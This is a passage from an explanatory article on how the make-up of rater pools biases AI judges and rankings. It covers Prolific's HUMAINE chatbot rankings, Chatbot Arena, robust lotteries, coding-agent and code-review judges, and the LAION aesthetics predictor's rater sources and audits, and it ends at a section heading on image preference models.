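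There is some evidence that people on Prolific are unusual in ways that matter for this ranking. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares 1,510 Americans surveyed through Prolific with 1,099 from Ipsos and other survey panels in late 2024. The researchers used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, and the resulting sample closely matched the census on age and sex. But 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample. The Prolific sample also showed less moral concern for AI, and differences in demographics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap. The study measured attitudes to AI rather than preferences between chatbots, but it suggests that a 60-year-old on Prolific has probably used AI more than most 60-year-olds, and weighting by age doesn't correct for that.

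### Younger and older favourites

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it really was the best-liked chatbot. A version of DeepSeek's V3 came second. The researchers also compared each chatbot's rank within each demographic group with its overall rank. On average, the ranks differed, in either direction, by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

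Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, shows the effect of age most clearly. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini's ranking improved with participants' age, and it came first among older participants in both countries. An American study that recruited only people under 35, as studies of students mostly do, would have ranked Magistral first. An automated judge trained on those votes would probably have favoured its answers too.

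The ranking dates from 2025 and has since changed. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that by June 2026 the project covered 51 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had dropped to fifth, behind three newer Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The age gap may last longer than the ranking, but its size could easily change as the chatbots change.

Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons on overall preference and 65% on trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little chance to judge safety. The second explanation seems likely to account for many of the ties, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. A tie may just mean that trust and safety never came up, which would make these ratings poor data for training an automated judge of safety.

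The five questions also overlap. In the later data, Prolific found that a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation across the five answers. People seem to form one overall impression that influences all their answers, so a chatbot's leads on several questions are not independent results. The paper is inconsistent about which chatbot led, putting Gemini first on all five questions in one place and DeepSeek first on communication style in another.

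### How much of the movement is noise

Below the top two, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and many of the lower-ranked chatbots are statistically indistinguishable. A few votes can change the order of chatbots that are nearly level. With roughly 2,000 comparisons in a stratum and 28 chatbots, each chatbot appears in about 140 comparisons on average, which gives its win rate a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The statistical model reduces this noise by using data from other groups, but a move of one or two places could still be due to chance.

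The strata were of similar size, so noise alone doesn't easily explain why the shift by age was about twice as large as the others. But partial pooling could have widened the contrast. It shrinks differences most on the traits with the weakest evidence, so it may have partly removed modest but real differences by ethnicity. The paper doesn't report how far the ranks still move when the age labels are shuffled at random among the raters and the model is fitted again, which would be one way to measure the noise.

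Ranks are also a poor measure of how strongly groups disagree. If one group prefers P to Q by 51% to 49% and another has the opposite preference, the two chatbots swap places, but the gap, which the bias formula depends on, is only 2 percentage points. An average shift of 2.8 places could therefore come from small differences in votes, particularly in the middle of the table.

Prolific now takes a similar view. It groups chatbots into statistical tiers and reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, but that figure comes from measures such as the length of people's comments, not from which chatbot they chose. It is more relevant that knowing a rater's profile did not help Prolific predict which answer that person would pick. Small tendencies still add up over thousands of votes. Models from DeepSeek and the leading model from Qwen ranked three to four places higher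 in the US than in the UK, and the reverse was true for Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models.

Prolific sells access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful sampling changes the results. That is a reason to want an outside check, and the company has released the paper's ratings so that others can do one. It also later found that demographics reveal very little about individuals, which is unlikely to help it sell demographic quotas.

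### The volunteers of Chatbot Arena

The best-known chatbot ranking, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and, since January 2026, Arena), has no quotas for its voters. Visitors enter a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its operators did not pay voters or require them to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange.

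Arena has since grown to more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its margins of error are therefore tiny, but as with the Facebook vaccine survey, a large sample doesn't remove bias. Arena says its community includes AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't say what share each group makes up. The operators of a similar French government site acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that their users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. The same is probably true of Arena.

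Nobody can weight Arena's public votes by age or politics, because the data don't include them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) had to track voters by scrambled identifiers based on their network addresses. They examined 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of chatbots that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same identifier, so a changing mix of voters can't fully explain the rise. In 2024, however, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that favored one chatbot over the other did not change.

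The same raters can therefore change their standards over time. The verdicts of a judge trained to label answers as acceptable or unacceptable would depend on when people supplied the training labels. Comparisons between two answers were much more stable, which is a point in favour of both Arena and HUMAINE.

Arena has one clear advantage, its reach. By early 2026 it had users in 150 countries, while HUMAINE covers only two. Arena's voters might be the closer match for a developer whose customers are enthusiasts around the world, though it is hard to be sure without demographic data.

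### Ranking chatbots when groups disagree

Arena and HUMAINE both rank chatbots in a single order, which may not fit the votes. People may prefer one chatbot to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines an alternative from voting theory that gives each chatbot a probability instead of a rank.

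For every pair, they calculate a margin, M, which is the share of votes for the first chatbot minus the share for the second. A lottery is a set of probabilities, p, for drawing one chatbot. It is a maximal lottery if the chatbot drawn wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent j:

Σ p_i × M_ij ≥ 0 for every j

At least one such lottery always exists. If one chatbot beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%.

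Their example has three chatbots and two groups of raters.

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| First v. second | 80% prefer the first | 80% prefer the first |
| Second v. third | 80% prefer the second | 80% prefer the second |
| First v. third | 80% prefer the first | 80% prefer the third |

For English speakers, the lottery always picks the first chatbot. Spanish speakers' preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so each of the three chatbots has a one-in-three chance. If the groups are pooled and English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the first chatbot narrowly beats the third and its probability is 100%. If they cast 49%, the third narrowly beats the first, and the probabilities become about 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%. A maximal lottery still produces a result when preferences are circular, but that result can be extremely sensitive to the make-up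 of the pool.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which make the worst result as good as possible over a range of group mixes. The most cautious version allows any mix. In the example, it picks the first chatbot two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, and wins at least 40% of the time in both groups, whatever the opponent. Always choosing the first chatbot would win only 20% of the time against the third among Spanish speakers. The most cautious lottery needs no census weights, because it protects every group regardless of size. But it still needs enough ratings from each group, given by people who are typical of that group.

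When Arena's votes were grouped by the language of the prompt, the ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery spread its choices over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and its worst result in any language group was better than the ordinary lottery's worst. Language is an imperfect stand-in for taste, because a chatbot may write worse Polish than English.

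The researchers also tried the method on HUMAINE's votes, grouped by ethnicity. Robust lotteries again raised the lowest group's win rate on votes held back for testing, and modestly lowered it for the groups that had done best. Grouping by age would have been a harder test, because HUMAINE's rankings differed most by age. A lottery is also most useful to a company that can offer several chatbots, since a developer who has to release only one still has to decide whose preferences to favor.

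## Judges trained on feedback from users of coding and research tools

Prolific paid HUMAINE's participants to compare chatbots. Many developers can get ratings more cheaply from the people who already use their tools. These users judge a tool on real work, which is a considerable advantage. But they use the tool because they or their employers chose it, and most of them never leave a rating.

### Star ratings for a coding agent

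OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands for a programmer. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra et al., 2026) studied about 15,000 people who used it for their own tasks through a website. After each piece of work, the chat window prompted the user to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars. Users gave ratings in about 5% of sessions. The researchers averaged the ratings within each of these 1,747 sessions, and the mean across sessions was 4.07 stars.

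They then trained models to predict a session's rating from 15 features. These were the user's mood, the number of messages they sent, the type of task, seven possible failings of the agent (such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little) and five actions in Git, the software that programmers use to record and share changes. A small language model inferred the mood, task and failings from the user's messages. The two most informative features were the user's mood and whether the agent had sent its code to the shared project.

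A random forest's predictions correlated best with the users' ratings, at 0.29, which means they accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ratings. Three prompted judges that read the whole session had correlations of 0.14 to 0.23. They were harsher than the users and missed the true rating by 1.7 to 2.1 stars on average, compared with about one star for the random forest. The random forest was closer partly because a trained model can learn how generous these users are. Correlation isn't affected by overall generosity, and by that measure the random forest's gain was modest.

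Nearly 1,000 people supplied the ratings, and 12.75% of them rated more than one session. If there were 1,000 raters, about 870 sessions, or half of the data, came from people who rated once, and the other half came from about 130 people. Most of them rated only two sessions, so a few dozen heavy users must have supplied a large part of the training data.

The researchers used the predictions to fill in for missing ratings when they compared versions of the agent. They estimated satisfaction with each version as

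mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

where λ sets how much the predictions count. This narrowed the margins of error by about 40% on average. In a comparison of two Claude models, the plausible range for the newer model's advantage shrank from between −4 and 12 percentage points to between 2 and 8.

The method works even with a poor predictor, but it assumes that the rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Suppose silent users are half a star less satisfied but behave the same way as users who leave ratings. The two mean predictions would then be equal, and the estimate would be almost half a star too high despite its small margin of error. The error would cancel out in a comparison of two versions only if it were the same for both. Chen and colleagues found that people who left ratings sent more messages, while the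 other features differed little. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the silent users were equally satisfied.

In a related project, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about 150,000 pieces of work from OpenHands. For 4% of them, they could measure how many of the agent's lines of code survived into the final version. They also trained the judge to predict 24 features of the interaction, so that it could learn from the rest. Judges trained only on standard coding tests were no better than chance at telling good real-world outcomes from bad ones, so feedback from real use clearly helps. But the survival measure covers only people whose work ends in a traceable, accepted change, which may leave out many beginners. Developers can use the judge to pick the best of several attempts or to choose training data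 for the agent, so the habits of the people the measure covers could affect everyone else's results.

### Thumbs up and down at Meta

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reviews code at Meta. One Llama model lists possible problems in a proposed change, and a second, the judge, scores each comment from 0 to 10. To train the judge, the team had a group of developers try an early version of the tool on about 1,500 code changes, mark each comment with a thumbs up or down, and write critiques. Some of the resulting "developer feedback" was partly written by a language model. Another Llama model graded and rewrote the critiques, and the researchers discarded the poor ones. If a developer had left no critique, they prompted the model to write one that matched the thumb.

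The researchers tested the judge on 200 reviews from the same body of feedback, half with a thumbs up and half with a thumbs down. It matched the developers' ratings on 62% of them, compared with 56% for the same Llama model without the extra training and 50% for guessing. The difference between the two models is 12 reviews, and each model's figure has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

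A separate check on 1,000 comments is more informative about what the training changed. The trained and untrained judges disagreed about the validity of 38 comments, and in 35 of those cases the trained judge rejected a comment that the untrained one accepted. The trained judge also gave lower average scores to the three kinds of comment that had drawn the most complaints. For comments about documentation, the average fell from 6.28 to 6.01.

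The judge does seem to have learned the developers' dislikes. Developers elsewhere might have disliked different things, and those on a project with many newcomers, for example, might welcome more comments about missing documentation. Wong and colleagues had no second group of raters, so they could not show whether other people's feedback would have produced a different judge.

The judge's scores also helped train the model that writes the comments, and they help decide which comments developers see. Meta has since rolled the tool out to more than 5,000 engineers. Developers can't give a thumbs up to a hidden comment, so if the team retrains the system on new feedback, as it plans to, the judge can learn about bad comments it let through but not about good ones it blocked. Each round of retraining could therefore amplify an early group's dislikes.

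### Prompted judges and research assistants

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompted judges could predict what users want from an assistant that tailors its reports on scientific literature to papers the user has picked. In tests with simulated users, prompted judges gave the assistant high marks. The researchers had checked many of these judges against one author's ratings of 30 to 50 examples for each measure, and revised the prompts where agreement was low.

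They then hired 21 computer science researchers through the freelancing site Upwork for 90-minute sessions. These users were satisfied with 73% of what the assistant produced. Their complaints about the rest included nine common problems that the automated tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise.

To test whether judges could have predicted these complaints, the researchers matched each disliked output with two that the same user had liked, and asked four prompted judges to predict the user's reaction to each. Always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better. The test was hard because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one. The researchers suggest training a judge on real users' data instead, but 21 computer scientists may not be the right users to learn from.

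Prompted judges also agreed poorly with a much larger group. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports correlations of no more than 0.35 between judges' and scientists' ratings of research ideas. The judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, but the experts' assessments did not support this.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a better result. Fifty people with graduate degrees and expertise in computing or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports. A prompted judge agreed with 68% of their individual verdicts, whereas two participants agreed with each other only 58% of the time. It may sound as if the judge outperformed the experts, but any judge that sides with the majority has this advantage. If a share p of people hold the majority view on a pair, two randomly chosen people agree with probability

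p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 58% when p is 70%. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore agree with about 70% of verdicts, so 68% is close to the best possible score. The estimate is rough because there were only 10 pairs of reports. More importantly, the majority is specific to this pool, and the same judge might do much worse with biologists.

Many checks of research-report judges use even fewer people. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) relied on 11 doctoral students in computer science from four North American universities. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used five experts from Upwork, who agreed with each other only 55% of the time. In that study, how deeply an expert knew the question also affected the assessment, so describing a pool only as "experts" is too vague.

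### Satisfaction inferred from behaviour

Most users never rate anything, so a judge could look at what they do instead. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried this with AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Behaviour is ambiguous, because someone who spends a minute on a linked page may be looking for what the summary left out or may have become curious after reading it. Their system, STaRS, therefore uses a language model to interpret each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neither before predicting a satisfaction score from one to five.

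The true scores came from a pop-up questionnaire that covered 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of one company's search engine. After STaRS was trained on 80% of the searches, its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.46 with users' scores. A larger language model, prompted to predict satisfaction without information about behaviour, reached 0.35. Training explains only part of the gap, because the larger model reached 0.41 when it followed STaRS's instructions without training, and fell back to 0.35 when the researchers removed the information about behaviour. In a laboratory study with 31 participants, untrained STaRS reached 0.41 and simple prompting 0.23.

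Behavioural data is useful, but it doesn't remove the bias in who gives feedback. STaRS learned to interpret users' actions from people who answered the questionnaire. If people who ignore such questionnaires also search differently, the system may misinterpret their actions.

### What a random split can't detect

These studies say very little about the people whose ratings they used.

| Source of ratings | What is known about the people | Who was in the test |
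|---|---|---|
| OpenHands users (Chen and colleagues) | About 83% used English; no age, gender, country, occupation or employer | Random sessions, from both new and repeat raters |
| Developers at Meta (Wong and colleagues) | One occupation and one employer; no age, gender or country | Reviews from the same feedback; no separation of developers reported |
| Researchers hired on Upwork (Balepur and colleagues) | Computer scientists in North America, Europe and Asia, some of them students and some in industry; no age, gender or named employers | The same 21 people; the judges had no training on ratings |
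| Search users (Wang and colleagues) | Users of one unnamed company's search engine; no age, gender, country, occupation or employer | New users of the same search engine |
| Laboratory searchers (Wang and colleagues) | 31 participants; no age, gender, country, occupation or employer | All 31 for untrained STaRS; new searches, not necessarily new people, for the trained rivals |

Chen and colleagues tested their predictor by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the rated sessions at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Cross-validation shows whether a model has learned patterns that hold across the pool or has only memorised examples. It can't detect sampling bias, because each random part has roughly the same mix of people as the whole.

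In the example from the opening section, each of the five parts would be about 80% group A, so a judge that always picks X would score about 62% on each part. The judge would agree with only 44% of the target population's choices, so the consistency of its scores would be falsely reassuring.

Geva and colleagues recommended keeping training and test raters separate. Splitting by user does this, and it would matter for the OpenHands data because about half of the rated sessions came from repeat raters. The search study kept each user's searches together. But new users drawn from the same pool would still have the same mix of people, so the judge in the example would still score 62%.

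Splitting the training and test data by group would expose the problem. If researchers trained a judge on A's votes alone, it would pick X and agree with 70% of A's votes but only 30% of B's. They could also train a judge on feedback from developers at several companies and test it on feedback from developers at another. This might reveal that the judge had learned one employer's house rules. Splitting by country could show whether a judge scores politeness as satisfaction. That seems a plausible risk for the OpenHands predictor, which relies heavily on the mood of users' messages.

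A drop in accuracy on a held-out group would not prove that the groups have different tastes, because companies and countries also differ in their tasks and programming languages. Researchers also can't hold out a group that supplied no ratings, or one they can't identify because nobody recorded who belonged to it.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) evaluates judges tailored to individuals, using 90 people and four kinds of planning task. If a judge will be used only for people it already has data on, it makes sense to test it on new tasks from those people rather than on new users.

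None of these studies tested whether judges inherit sampling bias from the users whose ratings they learn from. The prompted judges were not trained on users' ratings, and each trained judge learned from a single pool of users. Meta could run the test described in the opening section by having its own developers and those of another company rate the same comments on open-source code.

### Ratings that follow expectations

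Even a representative pool of users can give misleading ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 Americans on Prolific to each work with one of six language models. A page introduced the model either accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using it, people told it was a stronger model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those told it was a weaker one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed but remained after three tasks. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

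Changes in people's impressions were closely related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not to the quality of the work. Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings reflect expectations more than performance, which may be too strong. They measured quality with a prompted judge whose scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human raters' scores, and such a noisy measure could easily hide a real link between quality and impressions. The random assignment of descriptions is much better evidence that expectations affect ratings.

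A broader sample alone would not remove this error, because expectations change the group means themselves in the bias formula. If advertising raises every group's preference for X by 10 percentage points, a pool with exactly the right shares will still produce the inflated figure. Recruiting people with more or less experience of chatbots might not help either, since the effect did not vary with how often participants used them. Whether the effect of expectations counts as an error depends on the purpose of the ratings. A company measuring customer satisfaction should include it, but one comparing the quality of models' work should not.

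Arena and HUMAINE hide the model's name, which helps if people can't recognise the model from its style. When Meta's engineers checked the answers for a separate benchmark, they could see which model had written each comment, and Wong and colleagues suspect this favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Where hiding the name is impractical, Morabito and colleagues recommend measuring people's expectations and adjusting for them. Without such precautions, a judge trained on the ratings could learn to reward the style of whichever model had the best reputation at the time.

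## The LAION image scorer and the few hundred enthusiasts who rated for it

Most of the judges in the previous section served one product or one experiment, but the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive an image is, is used much more widely. Developers used its scores to select training images for the first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and researchers still grade generated images with it. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, built it in 2022 for LAION, a non-profit that publishes free AI datasets. He used ratings from photography hobbyists and AI enthusiasts.

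### How the predictor scores an image

The predictor doesn't work on the image directly. CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, first converts the image into 768 numbers, its embedding. Images with similar subjects and styles tend to have similar embeddings. The predictor then takes a weighted sum:

predicted rating = constant + Σ (weight × embedding value)

The program has several layers, but each is linear, so together they amount to this one sum. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between the predictions and people's average ratings. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the output as a prediction of how much people would say they like an image, from 1 to 10.

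LAION ran the predictor on 2.37 billion web images with English captions and published subsets at several thresholds. About 600 million images scored 5 or more, and the Stable Diffusion team trained on those. Only 12 million reached 6, 3 million reached 6.25 and 625,000 reached 6.5. Raising the threshold from 6.25 to 6.5 removed almost 80% of the remaining images, so even a small systematic error in the scores can greatly change which images pass a strict filter.

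Some developers of newer generators filter their data with other judges. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) uses the ArtiMuse scorer, and *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) uses a prompted judge and keeps the top 70% of images by aesthetic score. But the LAION predictor is still commonly used to evaluate generated images. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) uses it to check that tailoring images to a user doesn't make them uglier. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it to compare generators trained against ImageReward and two other reward models.

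### Who supplied the ratings

*The Algorithmic Gaze* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the predictor's three training sets using public files, a blog post and a YouTube video by Schuhmann.

| Training set | Images | Share of images | Raters | Mean ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 60% | Members of a photography contest site | 210.1 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 34% | 294 users of an image-generating bot | 1.2 |
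| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.48 |

AVA is the oldest and best documented of the three. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected its photographs and votes from DPChallenge, where photographers enter themed contests and score each other's work. Each photograph had between 78 and 549 votes. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

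The Simulacra ratings came from Discord, a chat platform. Users typed prompts, a bot generated the images, and users rated them from 1 to 10. LAION added the logo ratings to help the predictor handle images that contain text. Taylor and colleagues found the logo ratings only through an unlisted video Schuhmann had posted in LAION's Discord community.

### A few people with a lot of influence

The 50 most active Simulacra raters gave 87.4% of the ratings in that set. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports over 176,000 ratings in total, so those 50 people averaged about 3,100 each and the other 244 about 90. By the measure applied earlier to WebGPT, the set is equivalent to at most about 65 equal contributors, and LAION-Logos to at most 18.

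AVA's votes appear to be much less concentrated. Buschek and Thorp report that the site's top 50 reviewers wrote about 7.5 million reviews in total. If reviews are the same as votes, no 50 people could have supplied more than about 14% of AVA's roughly 54 million votes.

But training gives each image the same weight, no matter how many people rated it. The two smaller sets contain less than half a percent of all the ratings but 40% of the images. One Simulacra rating therefore had about 175 times as much influence as one AVA vote. If the 50 most active Simulacra raters' share of the images is close to their share of the ratings, they determined the target scores for roughly 30% of the predictor's training set.

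At least half the images in each of the smaller sets had only one rating. When Taylor and colleagues write that a single person chose most of the ratings, they probably mean that most images were rated by one person each, since they would have noted it if the same person had dominated both sets. A predictor can still work with one rating per image, because random errors largely cancel out over 146,372 images, but consistent tastes don't. If several of the busiest raters love fantasy castles, every castle they rate pushes the predictor's weights in the same direction. The Simulacra documentation warns of this kind of skew and describes the raters' likely tastes as "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

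### What an average hides

One AVA photograph, entered in a contest themed "Faceless", had a middling mean score of 5.46 but a variance of 5.27, which is very high for a 10-point scale. Judging by the comments, many voters found the picture funny, while others may have found it rude. Murray and colleagues found that photographs with high variance were often unconventional in style or subject, and they published the full distribution of votes so that others could study such disagreements.

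The predictor was trained only on average ratings. In the Simulacra and logo sets, most images had just one rater, so there was no disagreement to average. A single rating is a poor estimate of a group's opinion of a divisive image. For the "Faceless" photograph, one randomly chosen vote would typically differ from the mean by about 2 points, whereas an average of 210 votes would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.3.

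Who votes also affects the averages of divisive images most. Suppose group A gives an image 8 and group B gives it 4. In the pool from the opening section, which is 80% A, its average is 7.2, so it passes a threshold of 6.5. In the target population, which is 35% A, its average is 5.4 and it fails. An image that everyone scores 7 passes either way. A threshold on average ratings therefore works against unconventional images, except those the pool happens to like.

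Another problem with the AVA scores is that voters were judging each photograph as a contest entry. Murray and colleagues found that contests on gloomy themes such as "Despair" and "Fear" had some of the lowest average scores. A model trained on these scores without the themes could learn that sad pictures are bad, even if the voters were perfectly representative of the general population.

### Which images score highly

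Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections, using 6.5 as the threshold for a high score. The largest was LAION's own set of about 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5. For each of a list of words about identity, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and a high score:

PMI = log (share of high-scoring images with the word in their caption / share of all images with it)

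A positive value means the word is more common among the high-scoring images than in the whole collection. Captions mentioning women were more common there, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also overrepresented in the captions, while Jews and Muslims were underrepresented. Captions mentioning Asian or African people did better than those mentioning European or Latino people, although Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often leave whiteness unstated.

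These results describe captions rather than the people in the pictures. The captions come from the text that websites attach to images, and Buschek and Thorp found that this text was often written with search engines in mind. Captions that mention women might also accompany more portraits or fashion photographs, so the results don't show that the predictor would score a picture of a woman higher than an otherwise identical picture of a man. Because every image in the collection had already scored at least 4.5, the audit couldn't detect which groups the lower threshold had removed.

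The second collection was 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. Eleven of the museum's 19 departments had no images that scored this high. The table shows some of the departments.

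| Department | Images | Scoring at least 6.5 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 5.41 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 0 | 4.70 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 4.65 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.30 |

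Taylor and colleagues interpret this as an "imperial gaze" that ranks Western art above the rest. The absence of African, Islamic and Egyptian works from the top group supports this interpretation, but the medians don't fit it very well. The Greek and Roman department has the lowest median in the museum, although its art is Western, and the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scores slightly higher than medieval art. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects, such as pots, statues and armour, and high scores to flat pictures of scenes and people. Taylor and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation. To separate the two, they would need to compare works of the same kind, such as Persian and European paintings of similar subjects.

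The third collection, 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, avoids some of this problem because it contains mostly modern Western art. The scorer gave at least 6.5 to 5.9% of realist works, 5.3% of romantic works and 4.9% of impressionist works, but to only 0.5% of cubist works, 0.1% of pop art and none of the abstract expressionist works. By subject, cityscapes had the highest share at 11.7%, compared with 4.9% for portraits and 3.8% for landscapes.

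The lead for cityscapes may come largely from two painters of French street scenes, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Of their 384 works, 376 scored at least 6.5. If WikiArt classes all of these as cityscapes, only about 3.9% of cityscapes by other painters scored that high, almost the same rate as for landscapes. The gap between realistic and abstract art is much harder to explain away, since none of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6.5 or more.

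Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, found a compatible result on real faces, where the main effect of changing skin lightness was a penalty for altered pixels. But "photorealism" doesn't seem quite right, because Hokusai's prints look nothing like photographs, impressionist paintings did nearly as well as realist ones, and the museum's photographs had a lower median than its European paintings. The predictor seems to give higher scores to recognisable scenes in a fairly wide range of styles.

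### Did the raters cause it?

Taylor and colleagues suggest that these leanings may have come from how LAION built the predictor, including its reliance on English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Tracing the ratings shows that 50 people had extraordinary influence and that there is no good reason to treat the scores as representing the public's taste, but it doesn't show that different people would have produced a different predictor.

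The raters' demographics are partly guesswork. The Simulacra documentation describes its participants as largely WEIRD but states that nobody surveyed them. For AVA, Taylor and colleagues infer the raters' demographics from the website's language and the fact that less than a third of the world was online at the time. Both guesses are probably right about where most raters lived. The proportion of men is unknown, which matters if a "male gaze" explains the caption results. Murray and colleagues report that four of the five contests with the most votes per image involved nudes or lingerie. This is suggestive, but the number of votes doesn't affect an image's average score.

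The training images could also have produced much of the pattern. Sixty per cent of them were contest photographs, so the predictor had little chance to learn what people like about a bronze helmet or an abstract painting. Raters in Lagos or Jakarta, given the same photographs, might have produced a predictor that scored helmets just as low. In the Simulacra set, the users also chose the prompts, so their tastes influenced both the images and the ratings, and the two effects can't be separated in the data.

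CLIP is another possible source of bias. The predictor can score two images differently only if their CLIP embeddings differ, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the images it trained CLIP on. If CLIP gives similar embeddings to an image of a ceremonial mask and a shop's photograph of an ornament, the two will get similar scores whoever did the rating. Christian and colleagues found persistent differences between text reward models that were trained on identical preferences but started from different base models, and the same could easily be true of image scorers.

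Schuhmann also relied on his own taste. He tried several designs and chose the linear one because its rankings looked best "in our subjective view", although some of the others had slightly lower error. He also judged by eye how to combine the datasets. This is the selection route described in the opening section, with a pool of one or a few people. Its effect may have been small, since the candidates had presumably all learned from much the same ratings, but nobody can tell without comparing the predictor with the rejected versions.

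Taylor and colleagues didn't compare the predictor with one trained on another pool's ratings, though some of the materials for doing so exist. A copy of the project's files, camenduru's *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, includes versions whose names indicate they were trained only on AVA and the logos. Running one of these on the museum images would show how much the Simulacra set changed the scores, but not whether the change came from the 294 raters or from the images they rated. A similar project, *aesthetics scorer*, has the same limitation because it uses both ratings from a different community, AI Horde, and different images.

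The test of inheritance from the opening section would take little computation here, because the predictor is a weighted sum. Researchers would keep CLIP fixed, fit a separate set of weights to each group's ratings, and run each predictor on the museum's collection. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of aesthetic ratings, includes the raters' age, gender, education and nationality, which is the kind of information the test needs. If predictors fitted to different nationalities all scored oil paintings far above armour, the raters' nationality would be unlikely to explain the gap.

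## Image preference models, attractive faces and skin tone

The LAION predictor scores an image without its prompt, so a picture of a castle gets the same score whether the user asked for a castle or a bicycle. Newer image judges, usually called preference models, score an image together with its prompt. Widely used examples are PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series. Developers use preference models to compare image generators, pick the best of several outputs and train new generators.

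All of them learned from people's choices between images for the same prompt. PickScore and HPS v2 are modified versions of CLIP, which also supplies the LAION predictor's embeddings. Their score is

score = constant × (text embedding · image embedding)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The LAION predictor left CLIP unchanged, but here training adjusts CLIP itself until the images people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model that links images and text. All three turn the gap between two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula.

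### Who chose the images

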